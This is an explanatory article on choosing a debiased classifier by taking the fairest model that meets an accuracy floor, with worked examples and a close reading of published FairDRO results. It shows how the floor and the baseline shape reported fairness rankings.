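# Choosing a fair classifier subject to an accuracy floor, and how the selection rule changes reported results

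## Why a fair classifier has to be selected

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether an online comment is toxic. Classifiers learn from past examples, and many make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Researchers have developed many methods for reducing these differences, and most have a setting that controls how much accuracy the model gives up to treat groups more equally. At the extreme, the model treats groups equally but is much less accurate. Each setting can produce a different model, so someone has to choose among them. A common rule is to set the lowest acceptable accuracy, called the accuracy floor, and take the fairest model that meets it. Other rules can pick different models from the same experiments, so a published ranking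 of methods depends partly on the rule used.

### Accuracy and the fairness gaps

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, on which a decision ought not to turn. A protected group is the set of people who share one value of it. To see how researchers measure unequal treatment, take an invented lender with records of 200 past applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and a classifier that predicts who will repay. Setting the predictions against what happened gives a confusion table:

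| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, prediction "yes" (true positives, TP) | 54 | 28 |
| Repaid, prediction "no" (false negatives, FN) | 6 | 12 |
| Defaulted, prediction "yes" (false positives, FP) | 10 | 9 |
| Defaulted, prediction "no" (true negatives, TN) | 30 | 51 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, (TP + TN) / total. Here that is (54 + 30 + 28 + 51) / 200, or 81.5%.

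The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of actual positives, here the people who repaid, to whom the classifier gives a "yes". It is 54/60, or 90%, in group 1 and 28/40, or 70%, in group 2. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people who defaulted to whom the classifier gives a "yes". It is 25% in group 1 and 15% in group 2.

A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some such rate. Write Y for the true answer, Ŷ for the prediction and G for the group, with 1 standing for "yes" in Y and Ŷ. Demographic parity holds when both groups get a "yes" equally often, whatever the truth about them:

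demographic parity gap = |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)|

The lender's classifier approves 64 of 100 people in group 1 and 37 of 100 in group 2, a gap of 27 percentage points.

Equal opportunity compares only the people whose true answer is "yes", so its gap is the difference in true positive rates:

equal opportunity gap = |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2, Y = 1)|

That is 90% against 70%, or 20 points. Equalised odds adds the same comparison for people whose true answer is "no":

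equalised odds gaps = |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2, Y = y)|, for y = 0 and y = 1

The example now has two gaps, 20 points in true positive rates and 10 in false positive rates. Anyone who wants a single figure must combine them, for instance by taking the larger (20) or the average (15).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds as replacements for demographic parity, because demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the example, 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2 repaid, so a lender who predicted every outcome correctly would still have a demographic parity gap of 20 points, while the other gaps would be zero.

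A small gap alone is little evidence that a classifier is good. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, automatically satisfies equalised odds. If the lender approves all 200 applicants, every gap disappears, but accuracy drops to 50%. The loss of accuracy looks smaller on imbalanced data. In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, 75.2% of people are in the lower income class, so a model that always predicts that class is 75.2% accurate and has no gap. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, give this as their reason for reporting balanced accuracy, which is the unweighted average of the accuracies for each combination of class and group. The lender's classifier has accuracies of 90%, 75%, 70% and 85% on the four combinations, so its balanced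 accuracy is 80%. A constant classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any yes-or-no task, however imbalanced the data.

### How one method produces many models

The vanilla model is the one a developer gets from ordinary training, with no attempt to make it fairer. A debiasing method changes the data, the training or the outputs so that the classifier treats groups more equally. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) sort the 14 methods in their software library, *fairlib*, by when they act. Before training, a developer can resample the examples until the groups are equal in size; during training, add a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity that training minimises; and after training, adjust the finished model.

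Nearly all of these methods have a trade-off setting, a number that controls how much accuracy the model loses for fairness. For a penalty, this is the penalty's weight, and for resampling, it can be how far the data move from their original mix towards a balanced one. In *fairlib*, a trade-off setting of zero gives the vanilla model, and every other value gives a different model.

Repeated null-space projection, usually called INLP (for iterative null-space projection), makes the mechanism easy to follow. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it for classifiers that turn each text into a long list of numbers, a vector x, and then compute the class from x with a simple linear formula. Such vectors usually carry information about a person's group. A round of INLP begins by training a second linear classifier to guess the group from x. For two groups, this classifier's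 weights form a single direction w, and its guess depends only on how far x extends along w. The developer then subtracts that part of the vector (with w scaled to length one):

x′ = x − (w · x) w

w · x′ is now zero for everyone, so the group classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Other directions still contain information about group membership, so in the next round the developer trains a new group classifier on the x′ vectors and removes the direction it finds. After the last round, the developer retrains the final linear formula on the resulting vectors.

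Each round removes one dimension of the vector, along with the group information it carries. Some of that information is useful for the task. In Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies that a classifier must sort by profession, about 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women among the training biographies with group labels. A direction that separates women from men therefore also helps to separate nurses from surgeons, and removing it lowers accuracy.

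The number of rounds in INLP sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on tweets, with 80% of the happy tweets in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The unmodified model classified sentiment with 84% accuracy and a true-positive-rate gap of 45 points between the two groups of writers. INLP reduced the gap to 15 points and accuracy to 67%. Those figures come from one stopping point, and Ravfogel and colleagues call the number of rounds "somehow arbitrary". Over the first 180 rounds, accuracy barely fell while the gap shrank a great deal; after that, both fell faster. The final pair of figures alone therefore gives a rather poor idea of what the method can do.

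Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, give a wider view of the same dial. They applied INLP to Bias in Bios with four groups (women and men, from wealthy countries and from the rest of the world) and scored fairness on a scale where 100 means no gap. Their vanilla model scores roughly 82 for accuracy and 58 for fairness. Three of their INLP models score as follows on test data:

| Accuracy | Fairness |
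|---|---|
| 81.4 | 62.4 |
| 53.8 | 75.0 |
| 29.8 | 100.0 |

The model in the bottom row is perfectly fair but nearly useless. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so its accuracy is about what always answering "professor" would achieve, and that is probably close to what the model does. All three rows are results for INLP on Bias in Bios, so a paper could report any of them under that name.

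### The data behind the numbers

Developers normally divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit each model on the training data, then compare the models on the validation data (also called development data) to choose one. They use the test data only at the end, to measure the chosen model. For Bias in Bios, Ravfogel and colleagues used 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for validation and 98,344 for testing. The separation matters because a developer who chooses by test scores will tend to favour a model that was lucky on those particular examples, and the reported score will then tend to overstate how well the model performs on new ones.

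A classifier that is fair on its training data may not be fair on new data. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) applied three debiasing methods to nine datasets and repeated every experiment over 100 different splits into training and test data. On the test data, they found every combination of higher or lower accuracy with higher or lower fairness.

The table below lists six datasets that recur in experiments on selection. Jung and colleagues used the first five as shown, but other researchers sometimes choose different target classes or groups.

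| Dataset | Contents | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 45,000 census records | does the person earn over $50,000 a year? | women, men |
| COMPAS | about 5,000 criminal defendants | will the defendant re-offend? | white, non-white |
| UTKFace | over 20,000 photographs of faces | which of three age bands? | four ethnic groups |
| CelebA | about 200,000 photographs of celebrities | is the hair blond? | women, men |
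| CivilComments | about 450,000 online comments | is the comment toxic? | five ethnic categories that comments mention |
| Bias in Bios | nearly 400,000 web biographies | which of 28 professions? | women, men; sometimes also by wealth of home country |

### The trade-off curve, and why it names no winner

The candidate pool is the set of trained models from which somebody must pick one. Each candidate can be plotted by its accuracy and its fairness gap. A candidate can be discarded if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, nobody has a reason to use a model with 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap when another has 82% accuracy and an 8-point gap. The remaining candidates form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, where a fairer model is always less accurate.

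That trade-off is an empirical pattern with exceptions. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) simulated property-tax assessments, a task of predicting prices rather than classes. Gains in accuracy from extra data about each house coincided with gains in fairness more than 99% of the time. Debiasing can also raise accuracy. On CelebA, Jung and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 85.8% and a gap of 14.2 points for the vanilla model, against 91.0% and 4.4 points for the debiasing method MFD. On Bias in Bios, another method, INLP, raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% when the classifier worked from plain word counts.

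Usually no single model has both the highest accuracy and the smallest fairness gap. The trade-off curve then contains several models, none of which beats another on both measures. A bank or hospital can use only one model for a given decision, so it has to choose among them using a criterion the curve doesn't provide, such as how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap.

If one method's curve lies above another's along its whole length, the first method is better and no selection is needed, but curves often cross. Shen and colleagues plotted results on Bias in Bios for INLP and FairSCL, a method that adds extra terms to the training objective. Their set-up differed from that of Han and colleagues. Among models with accuracy of at least 0.70, INLP's best fairness score was higher, at about 0.95 compared with 0.89 for FairSCL. Among models with a fairness score of at least 0.96, FairSCL's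 best accuracy was higher, at about 0.53 compared with 0.49 for INLP. Han and colleagues conclude that if two curves intersect anywhere, the plot can show which method is better over a given range but not which is better overall.

A plot with ten crossing curves is hard to read and quote, so researchers usually pick one model per method and report its accuracy and fairness gap in a table. The selection rule is the procedure they use to pick that model. Agrawal and colleagues observe that nobody will use a debiased model whose performance has dropped too far, so a practical rule can start by limiting that drop. Jung and colleagues set a numerical limit of this kind. Alongside their curves, they report each method's smallest fairness gap among models that keep at least 95% of the vanilla model's accuracy.

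## The accuracy-floor rule, step by step

The 95% limit that Jung and colleagues apply is one case of a more general rule. Someone fixes a floor share, written τ (the Greek letter tau), and multiplies the vanilla model's accuracy by it to get the accuracy floor. The rule then takes the fairest candidate that is at least that accurate. With C for the candidate pool, m for any model in it and v for the vanilla model, it picks the model that solves

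minimise gap(m) over all m in C, subject to accuracy(m) ≥ τ × accuracy(v)

If the vanilla model is 84% accurate and τ is 0.95, the floor is 0.95 × 84% = 79.8%. The rule excludes any model even slightly below the floor, however fair it is, and ignores differences in accuracy among the models that pass.

### The procedure

1. Fix τ, the measure of accuracy and the fairness gap before looking at any results.
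2. Train the vanilla model, measure its accuracy on the validation data and multiply by τ.
3. Train the debiasing method once for each trade-off setting on a list.
4. Measure the accuracy and the gap of every resulting model on the same validation data.
5. Discard every model below the floor.
6. Pick the remaining model with the smallest gap. If two models tie, take the more accurate one.
7. Measure the chosen model on the test data, and report both its accuracy and its gap.

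To compare several debiasing methods, a researcher repeats steps 3 to 7 for each of them with the same floor.

Step 3 takes most of the work. Jung and colleagues searched values of the trade-off setting from 0.01 to 100 for FairDRO, the debiasing method they propose, and from 0.01 to 10,000 for a rival method, MFD. They repeated every experiment with four random seeds (the starting points for the random parts of training) and averaged the results. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) searched for each method's best settings on each dataset separately and used more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

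### When no candidate passes

The formula has no solution if every candidate falls below the floor, so a complete rule needs a fallback. In that case, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, report the method's most accurate model. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), a paper on ranking cases by value, returns to the unmodified baseline instead. This second fallback amounts to adding the baseline to every candidate pool, since the baseline passes any floor set at 100% or less of its own accuracy and so at least one candidate always qualifies.

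These fallbacks can produce very different tables. Suppose the floor is 79.8% and a method has only two candidates, one with 78% accuracy and a 4-point gap and one with 74% accuracy and a 2-point gap, so neither passes. Under the first fallback, the table lists 78% and 4 points for the method, and a reader who looks only at the gaps may conclude that it beat a rival whose best passing model has a 6-point gap. Under the second, the table lists the vanilla model's accuracy and gap, which makes the method look as if it had no effect. The first fallback gives more information about the method, but only if the table marks the failure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which uses a related rule, marks such entries with an asterisk.

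Jung and colleagues' table of CelebA results probably includes a method that misses the accuracy floor without being marked as such. The method, RW, reweights each training example by a fixed formula. It has no trade-off setting, so it produces only one candidate, with an accuracy of 77.6%. A floor of 95% of the vanilla model's accuracy would be 81.5%.

### A worked example

Take an invented vanilla model and five debiased models from one method:

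| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Share of vanilla accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 84 | 18 | 100% |
| A | 83.5 | 14 | 99.4% |
| B | 82 | 9 | 97.6% |
| C | 80 | 6 | 95.2% |
| D | 77 | 3 | 91.7% |
| E | 60 | 0 | 71.4% |

With no floor, the rule selects E, which has no gap but misclassifies about 40% of people. A 98% floor requires an accuracy of at least 82.32%. Only A and the vanilla model reach it, so the rule selects A. A 95% floor requires 79.8%, so B and C also qualify, and the rule selects C because it has the smallest gap. A 90% floor requires 75.6%, and the rule selects D.

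All six models are on the trade-off curve, so the rule selects each of them at some floor. B has half the vanilla model's gap and is two points less accurate, and many people would probably choose it if they saw the whole list. The rule doesn't select B at any of the three round-numbered floors, because B is selected only when the floor share is between about 95.3% and 97.6%. The reported gap also changes in jumps. Lowering the floor from 98% to 95% reduces the gap from 14 points to 6, but lowering the floor further to 92% changes nothing.

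Now add a second method with three models: F (83% accuracy, 10-point gap), G (79.9%, 7 points) and H (76%, 5 points).

| Floor share | Lowest accuracy allowed | First method | Second method | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83.16% | A, 14 points | none passes | first method |
| 98% | 82.32% | A, 14 points | F, 10 points | second method |
| 95% | 79.8% | C, 6 points | G, 7 points | first method |
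| 90% | 75.6% | D, 3 points | H, 5 points | first method |

The winner changes because the two trade-off curves cross at an accuracy of about 82%. Just above that point, the second method is fairer for a given accuracy, and below it the first method is. Two researchers with the same trained models could therefore publish opposite rankings without either making a mistake, if one used a floor of 98% and the other 95%. At 99% the ranking flips again because the second method has no model that accurate.

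The second method's one win comes from F. Its other two models, G and H, can't win at any floor because C beats G and D beats H on both measures.

### One goal as a limit, the other as a target

The accuracy-floor rule is an example of the ε-constraint method, a standard technique for problems with two conflicting goals. *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024) credits the method to Haimes in 1971. It turns one goal into a limit, written ε (epsilon), and optimises the other within it. That paper caps unfairness and maximises accuracy, whereas the accuracy-floor rule sets a minimum for accuracy and minimises the gap. In the invented pool, capping the gap at 9 points and maximising accuracy would select B. Shen and colleagues call both versions "Constrained Selection" and describe them as a common way to choose a debiased model.

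Changing the limit in small steps traces out the trade-off curve. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) does this with a training method that caps unfairness. The first run minimises prediction error alone, which shows how unfair an unrestricted model is. Further runs cap unfairness at evenly spaced values between zero and that level, and each adds a point to the curve. The choice of limit determines which of these points is selected as the result.

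### From a training constraint to a reporting rule

An early version of the accuracy floor was part of training itself. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) proposed to train a classifier by solving

minimise unfairness(θ), subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its loss (the measure of error that training minimises) and θ* for the parameters that ordinary training would give. Unfairness is the size of the statistical association between a person's group and their distance from the classifier's dividing line, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. γ (gamma) is the share by which the loss may rise above its value at θ*. Setting γ to zero gives the fairest model with no increase in loss. A stricter version sets a separate limit on the loss for each person in the training data.

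The argument for this form came from the law on disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage one group more than another. The "business necessity" clause allows an employer some disparate impact when performance requires it, but no more than that level of performance requires. This requirement is close to the accuracy-floor rule stated in words.

An accuracy constraint applied during training lets the algorithm search a continuous range of models for the fairest one within the limit. A selection rule applied after training can choose only among the models already trained, and the invented pool has none between 80% and 82%. But the selection rule works with any debiasing method, including those that can't take an accuracy constraint, and it uses accuracy on new examples instead of loss on the training data.

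Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, used the floor for selection. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, and tuned them by ten-fold cross-validation. This splits the data into ten parts and uses each part in turn to validate a model trained on the other nine. They first found the settings with the highest accuracy, then shortlisted all settings above 90% of that accuracy and chose the one with the smallest equal opportunity gap. They had fixed the strength of their fairness constraint in advance, so they were choosing among ordinary settings, such as how heavily the classifier penalises errors. They called the procedure novel and described it as a sanity check. They also applied it to support vector machines without the fairness constraint, which let them see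 whether careful selection alone would make a classifier fair.

Their floor was a percentage of the best accuracy in the search, and the choice of reference accuracy matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a debiasing method's best accuracy is 70% on a task where the vanilla model reaches 84%. A floor of 90% of the method's own best is 63%, which at least one candidate is certain to pass, while a floor of 90% of the vanilla model's accuracy is 75.6%, which no candidate passes.

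Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, set the threshold two points below the best baseline accuracy instead of at a share of it. Among the debiased models above that threshold, they chose the one with the smallest gap. Their example is a method that reweights training examples, on Bias in Bios. The best baseline accuracy on the validation data was 75.7%, so the threshold was 73.7%, or 97.4% of the reference. But the vanilla model scored 82.3% on the test data, so the reference was probably a weaker model and the floor less strict than 97.4% suggests. The selected reweighting model scored 74.7% on the test data, about 91% of the vanilla model's accuracy, so a floor of 95% of vanilla accuracy would probably have excluded it.

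The same paper shows how researchers chose models without a stated rule. For INLP, which removes group information round by round, they hand-picked a round where accuracy had barely dropped and fairness had improved greatly. Researchers who used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict people's groups from the first model's internal data, also picked by hand, but their strategies varied slightly with the task. The advantage of a numerical floor is that someone else can apply it and get the same answer.

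Jung, Chun and Moon set their floor at 95% of vanilla accuracy for two photograph datasets, UTKFace and CelebA, and at 90% for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They studied the case where only some training examples have group labels. Their method, CGL, trains a classifier to guess the missing labels and assigns random labels where that classifier is unsure. On COMPAS, the CGL models selected by the rule had smaller gaps but slightly lower accuracy than some alternatives, so these results don't show whether CGL was better or had only given up more accuracy.

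To answer this, they plotted the full trade-off curves for CGL and for a simpler strategy that treats every guessed label as correct, with 10% of the group labels available. CGL's curve was better throughout, and they took this as support for their selection rule. The result is good evidence for CGL in that experiment but weak evidence for the rule, because almost any sensible rule leads to the same choice when one curve is better throughout. The comparison doesn't test the rule on curves that cross, where it could go wrong.

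In the FairDRO paper two years later, Jung and colleagues used 95% for every dataset, including COMPAS. Rules of this form are still in use. *Yielding Fairness* applies a 95% floor to capture, a value-weighted measure of performance, and adds limits so that neither group has a higher complaint level than under the baseline. Some researchers use only the accuracy floor. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer-protection law, discards models whose accuracy is more than 10% below the best in the search, then plots the 250 to 464 models that remain for each dataset by accuracy and disparity.

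### Reading FairDRO's results under other floors

FairDRO's published tables are a good example of how much readers can learn from a selected result. Within each class, FairDRO's training gives more weight to groups on which the model makes more errors than average, and less weight, sometimes negative, to groups on which it makes fewer. Its trade-off setting limits how far the weights can move. Jung and colleagues measure the gap by taking the largest difference between groups in the share of cases classified correctly in each class, then averaging over the classes. For a yes-or-no task, this is the average of the two equalised odds gaps. They measure accuracy as balanced accuracy.

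The table below gives their results on Adult and COMPAS, with the share of the vanilla model's accuracy that each selected model keeps. The seven methods between the vanilla model and FairDRO are existing ones. The first three reweight or resample the training data, the next two add penalties, and EGR and PL train under explicit fairness constraints.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Gap | Share kept | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap | Share kept |
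|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 81.95 | 6.83 | 100% | 63.29 | 14.51 | 100% |
| RW | 81.98 | 6.84 | 100.0% | 63.29 | 14.87 | 100.0% |
| LBC | 81.21 | 4.92 | 99.1% | 62.04 | 6.03 | 98.0% |
| FairBatch | 81.63 | 5.75 | 99.6% | 62.38 | 6.71 | 98.6% |
| Cov | 78.68 | 5.08 | 96.0% | 60.31 | 7.58 | 95.3% |
| Rényi | 77.09 | 4.86 | 94.1% | 61.44 | 6.77 | 97.1% |
| EGR | 80.59 | 6.03 | 98.3% | 60.66 | 7.47 | 95.8% |
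| PL | 79.49 | 2.55 | 97.0% | 61.95 | 6.73 | 97.9% |
| FairDRO | 79.23 | 1.99 | 96.7% | 61.97 | 5.20 | 97.9% |

FairDRO has the smallest gap on both datasets. On Adult, it cuts the gap from 6.83 points to 1.99 and keeps 96.7% of vanilla accuracy, so it passes a 95% floor. A 98% floor would require 80.31% accuracy and exclude it. The rule would then pick a different FairDRO model, which the table doesn't report. The Rényi model's 94.1% on Adult is below the 95% floor, which is possible because scores vary from one set of data to another.

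Raising the floor only removes candidates, so a method's smallest gap can only stay the same or grow. At 98%, FairDRO's gap on Adult would therefore be at least 1.99 points. It would presumably be no more than about 6.83, because a very low trade-off setting gives nearly the vanilla model. LBC's selected model keeps 99.1% of vanilla accuracy, so it would still be LBC's choice at 98%, with a gap of 4.92. Because that figure lies inside FairDRO's possible range, the table alone can't show which method would have the smaller gap, though Jung and colleagues' plot of the full curves favours FairDRO. Strictly, this reasoning applies to the scores used for selection, which may differ a little from the published ones.

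On COMPAS, a 98% floor would require 62.02% accuracy. FairDRO's selected model would miss it by 0.05 points, and LBC's would pass by 0.02. Loosening the floor to 90% could also change the results, because every method with a trade-off setting might have a fairer model that qualifies. PL, at 2.55 points on Adult, is close enough to FairDRO that it could overtake it.

FairDRO's result on UTKFace is more secure. Its selected model has the smallest gap of any method in the comparison, 14.25 points, and is more accurate than the vanilla model (79.48% versus 78.83%). FairDRO would keep its lead at any floor from 95% to 100% of vanilla accuracy, because its model would still qualify and a stricter floor could not shrink the other methods' gaps. MFD's selected model has a larger gap, 16.08 points, but is 2.35 points more accurate than FairDRO's. The rule does not count that extra accuracy.

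Methods other than FairDRO have the smallest gaps on the other two datasets. On CivilComments, LBC's gap is 7.04 points and FairDRO's is 7.07, although LBC is 1.8 points less accurate. On CelebA, PL has the smallest gap in Jung and colleagues' table, at 1.46 points against FairDRO's 2.57, although they write that FairDRO outperforms the other methods on the gap. PL is 4.7 points less accurate than FairDRO on CelebA (83.23% against 87.95%), but this difference does not count under the rule because PL's model clears the floor.

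Jung and colleagues also tested simplified versions of FairDRO to see which parts mattered. One version adds a direct penalty for differences in loss between groups. On UTKFace, its selected model has an accuracy of 77.25% and a gap of 12.33 points, smaller than the full method's 14.25, so it ranks above the full method under the accuracy-floor rule. But Jung and colleagues conclude from the trade-off curves that the full method is better on every dataset. These results could both be correct, because each curve joins a method's best models with lines. The points on a line between two models are combinations of accuracy and fairness that neither model has, so the selection rule can't pick them.

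## How high the floor should be, and who decides

In the FairDRO paper, Jung and colleagues explain why a comparison based on one model per method needs an accuracy floor, but not why they set it at 95%. The choice matters because the same percentage can let a model lose a small part of what it has learned on one dataset and a large part on another.

### How much skill a floor gives away

Some accuracy takes no skill. On a yes-or-no task, a constant classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so a model that scores 63% is only 13 points better than one that ignores its inputs. Write c for the constant classifier's accuracy and A₀ for the vanilla model's. The vanilla model's skill is then A₀ − c. A floor share of τ lets accuracy fall from A₀ to τA₀, a loss of (1 − τ)A₀. As a share of the vanilla model's skill, the permitted loss is

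(1 − τ) × A₀ / (A₀ − c)

On Adult, the vanilla model in the FairDRO paper has a balanced accuracy of 81.95%, which is 31.95 points above the 50% a constant classifier would score. A 95% floor permits a loss of 0.05 × 81.95, or about 4.1 points, which is 13% of that margin. The table applies the formula to all five datasets in the paper. UTKFace has three classes, so a constant classifier scores only 33.3% there.

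| Dataset | Constant classifier | Vanilla model | Skill lost at a 95% floor | Skill lost at a 90% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 33.3% | 78.83% | 9% | 17% |
| CelebA | 50% | 85.80% | 12% | 24% |
| Adult | 50% | 81.95% | 13% | 26% |
| CivilComments | 50% | 78.12% | 14% | 28% |
| COMPAS | 50% | 63.29% | 24% | 48% |

COMPAS is the hardest of the five tasks, and a 95% floor allows almost twice the loss of skill there as on Adult. In their earlier paper, Jung and colleagues set the floor for COMPAS at 90%. At the accuracies in the table, a model could lose nearly half its skill and still meet that floor.

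The formula also changes how the published results look. FairDRO's selected model keeps 96.7% of vanilla accuracy on Adult and 97.9% on COMPAS, so fairness seems to reduce performance less on COMPAS. But the model keeps 91.5% of vanilla skill on Adult and 90.1% on COMPAS, so by that measure the loss is slightly larger on COMPAS. The penalty method Cov passes the floor on COMPAS with 95.3% of vanilla accuracy but loses 22% of the skill.

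A researcher who wants the floor to mean the same thing on every dataset could define it in terms of skill. Requiring a model to keep 90% of the vanilla model's skill would be equivalent to a floor share of 96.1% on Adult and 97.9% on COMPAS.

### When a constant classifier passes

If the permitted loss is at least as large as the vanilla model's skill, a model can lose all its skill and still qualify. That happens when (1 − τ)A₀ ≥ A₀ − c, which simplifies to

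c ≥ τA₀

Suppose that 90% of cases belong to one class and the vanilla model is 92% accurate. A floor set at 95% of the vanilla model's accuracy is then 87.4%. A constant classifier that always predicts the larger class is 90% accurate, so it passes, and its gap is zero. No model can have a smaller gap, so the rule selects the constant classifier unless the pool contains a more accurate model that also has no gap. The floor would exclude the constant classifier only if it were set above 90/92, or about 97.8%, of the vanilla model's accuracy.

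This can happen only if the candidate pool contains such a model, but strong trade-off settings can produce one, as INLP appears to have done on Bias in Bios. On Adult, the constant classifier has 75.2% standard accuracy, so it passes a 95% floor whenever the vanilla model is at most 79.2% accurate, and a 90% floor whenever the vanilla model is at most 83.6% accurate. The same problem arises in the part of CivilComments that Jung and colleagues used, where about 80% of comments are not toxic.

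Balanced accuracy largely removes the danger. A constant classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50% on a yes-or-no task, so it can pass a floor set at 95% of the vanilla model's score only if the vanilla model scores 52.6% or less. However, Jung and colleagues concede that balanced accuracy may not reflect a loss of accuracy in the majority group, which is a real concern in practice.

Their counts for Adult show how large this effect could be. The dataset has about 21,000 low-income men and about 1,700 high-income women, and balanced accuracy gives each set a quarter of the weight. One high-income woman therefore counts as much as 12 or 13 low-income men. A 95% floor lets balanced accuracy fall by 4.1 points, which could come entirely from a 16-point fall in accuracy for low-income men. That would add about 3,400 wrong predictions and lower standard accuracy by 7.6 points. The same fall for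 high-income women would add only about 270 wrong predictions. A floor on balanced accuracy does little to limit how many people a debiased model misclassifies, so a developer who cares about that number also needs a limit on standard accuracy.

### Choosing the baseline

A floor set as a share of a reference model's accuracy is easier to pass when the reference model is weak. In the invented pool from the previous section, the vanilla model is 84% accurate, and a 95% floor selects model C, with a 6-point gap. If the researcher had trained the vanilla model carelessly and it had reached only 80%, the floor would drop from 79.8% to 76%, and the rule would select model D, with a 3-point gap. The reported gap would halve without any improvement in the debiasing method. A researcher who tunes a new method thoroughly and the vanilla model lightly can get this benefit unintentionally.

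The vanilla model in the FairDRO paper probably sets a higher floor than ordinary training would have. Jung and colleagues trained it, like all the rival methods, to minimise a loss that gives every combination of class and group equal weight, and they report that this raised balanced accuracy for most methods.

More data can also strengthen the reference model and so raise the floor. In their earlier paper, Jung and colleagues trained a vanilla model on UTKFace and measured the largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups in any age band. The model was 80.3% accurate with a gap of 39 points. Adding 73,377 photographs from another dataset, FairFace, raised accuracy to 81.2% and cut the gap to 24 points, slightly below the 25 points that the debiasing method MFD achieved on UTKFace alone.

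If the vanilla model is weak, researchers can instead set the floor as a percentage of the best accuracy of any method in the comparison. On CelebA, the vanilla model scores 85.80% in the FairDRO paper, but MFD's selected model scores 90.97%. Taking 95% of MFD's figure raises the floor from 81.5% to 86.4%. FairDRO's selected model would still pass, at 87.95%. The vanilla model would fail, and so would PL's selected model, which has the smallest gap in the table but an accuracy of 83.23%. But the floor then depends on which methods the researcher includes. Adding one very accurate method can disqualify models that passed before, and two papers that compare different methods can have different floors on the same dataset.

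A floor can also be a fixed number of points below the reference, such as the two-point margin used by Han and colleagues. Two points are 6% of the vanilla model's skill on Adult and 15% on COMPAS, so a margin in points is even less uniform across these two tasks than a percentage. But for very accurate models, a percentage can be far too loose. If the vanilla model is 99% accurate, a floor set at 95% of its accuracy is about 94%, which lets errors rise from 10 to about 60 per 1,000 cases, whereas a two-point margin lets them rise to 30.

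### What a developer would have to know

In a published comparison, the accuracy floor can be set by convention, as long as it is the same for every method. A company that will use the model needs a better reason for its choice of floor, because that choice determines how many more mistakes the model will make and who will be affected by them.

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, discuss this choice for a bank that screens new accounts for fraud, where a false positive means refusing an account to a legitimate customer. They suggest that an organisation might decide how many dollars it will spend to avoid one more false positive in the disadvantaged group, which would set the trade-off. Without such a price, they would show stakeholders all the models on the trade-off curve and let them choose.

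Setting an accuracy floor is different from weighing each loss of accuracy against the gain in fairness. Under a 95% floor, losing the first 5% of accuracy doesn't count against a model, and any further loss rules it out, however much fairer it is. Few businesses have costs that follow this pattern. A floor is easier to defend when something outside the model sets a minimum, such as a contract that specifies how much fraud the system must catch.

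The same experiments suggest that a strict floor could exclude much fairer models. Cruz and colleagues trained 10,000 configurations of five learning algorithms on each of three datasets and found that models with similar performance differed widely in fairness. A developer could therefore choose a much fairer model with little loss of performance. They also compared a search that scored both fairness and performance with one that scored performance alone. For the bank, the first search found models with 111% better fairness that caught 6% less fraud. A 95% floor on the share of fraud caught would exclude a model with exactly that loss.

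### Why a strict floor can be cheap

The spread that Cruz and colleagues found is an example of model multiplicity, the existence of many models with nearly equal accuracy that make different predictions about particular people or groups. Black, Raghavan and Barocas examined the idea in 2022. The lender in the first section shows how it can affect fairness. That classifier makes 37 mistakes on 200 applicants and has a 20-point equal opportunity gap. Here is another possible classifier for the same applicants:

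| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, prediction "yes" | 51 | 34 |
| Repaid, prediction "no" | 9 | 6 |
| Defaulted, prediction "yes" | 8 | 14 |
| Defaulted, prediction "no" | 32 | 46 |

This model also makes 37 mistakes, so its accuracy is still 81.5%, but its true positive rate is 85% in both groups. The equal opportunity gap is therefore zero, and the demographic parity gap has fallen from 27 points to 11. If training can produce such a model, even a 100% floor leaves room for a large improvement in fairness.

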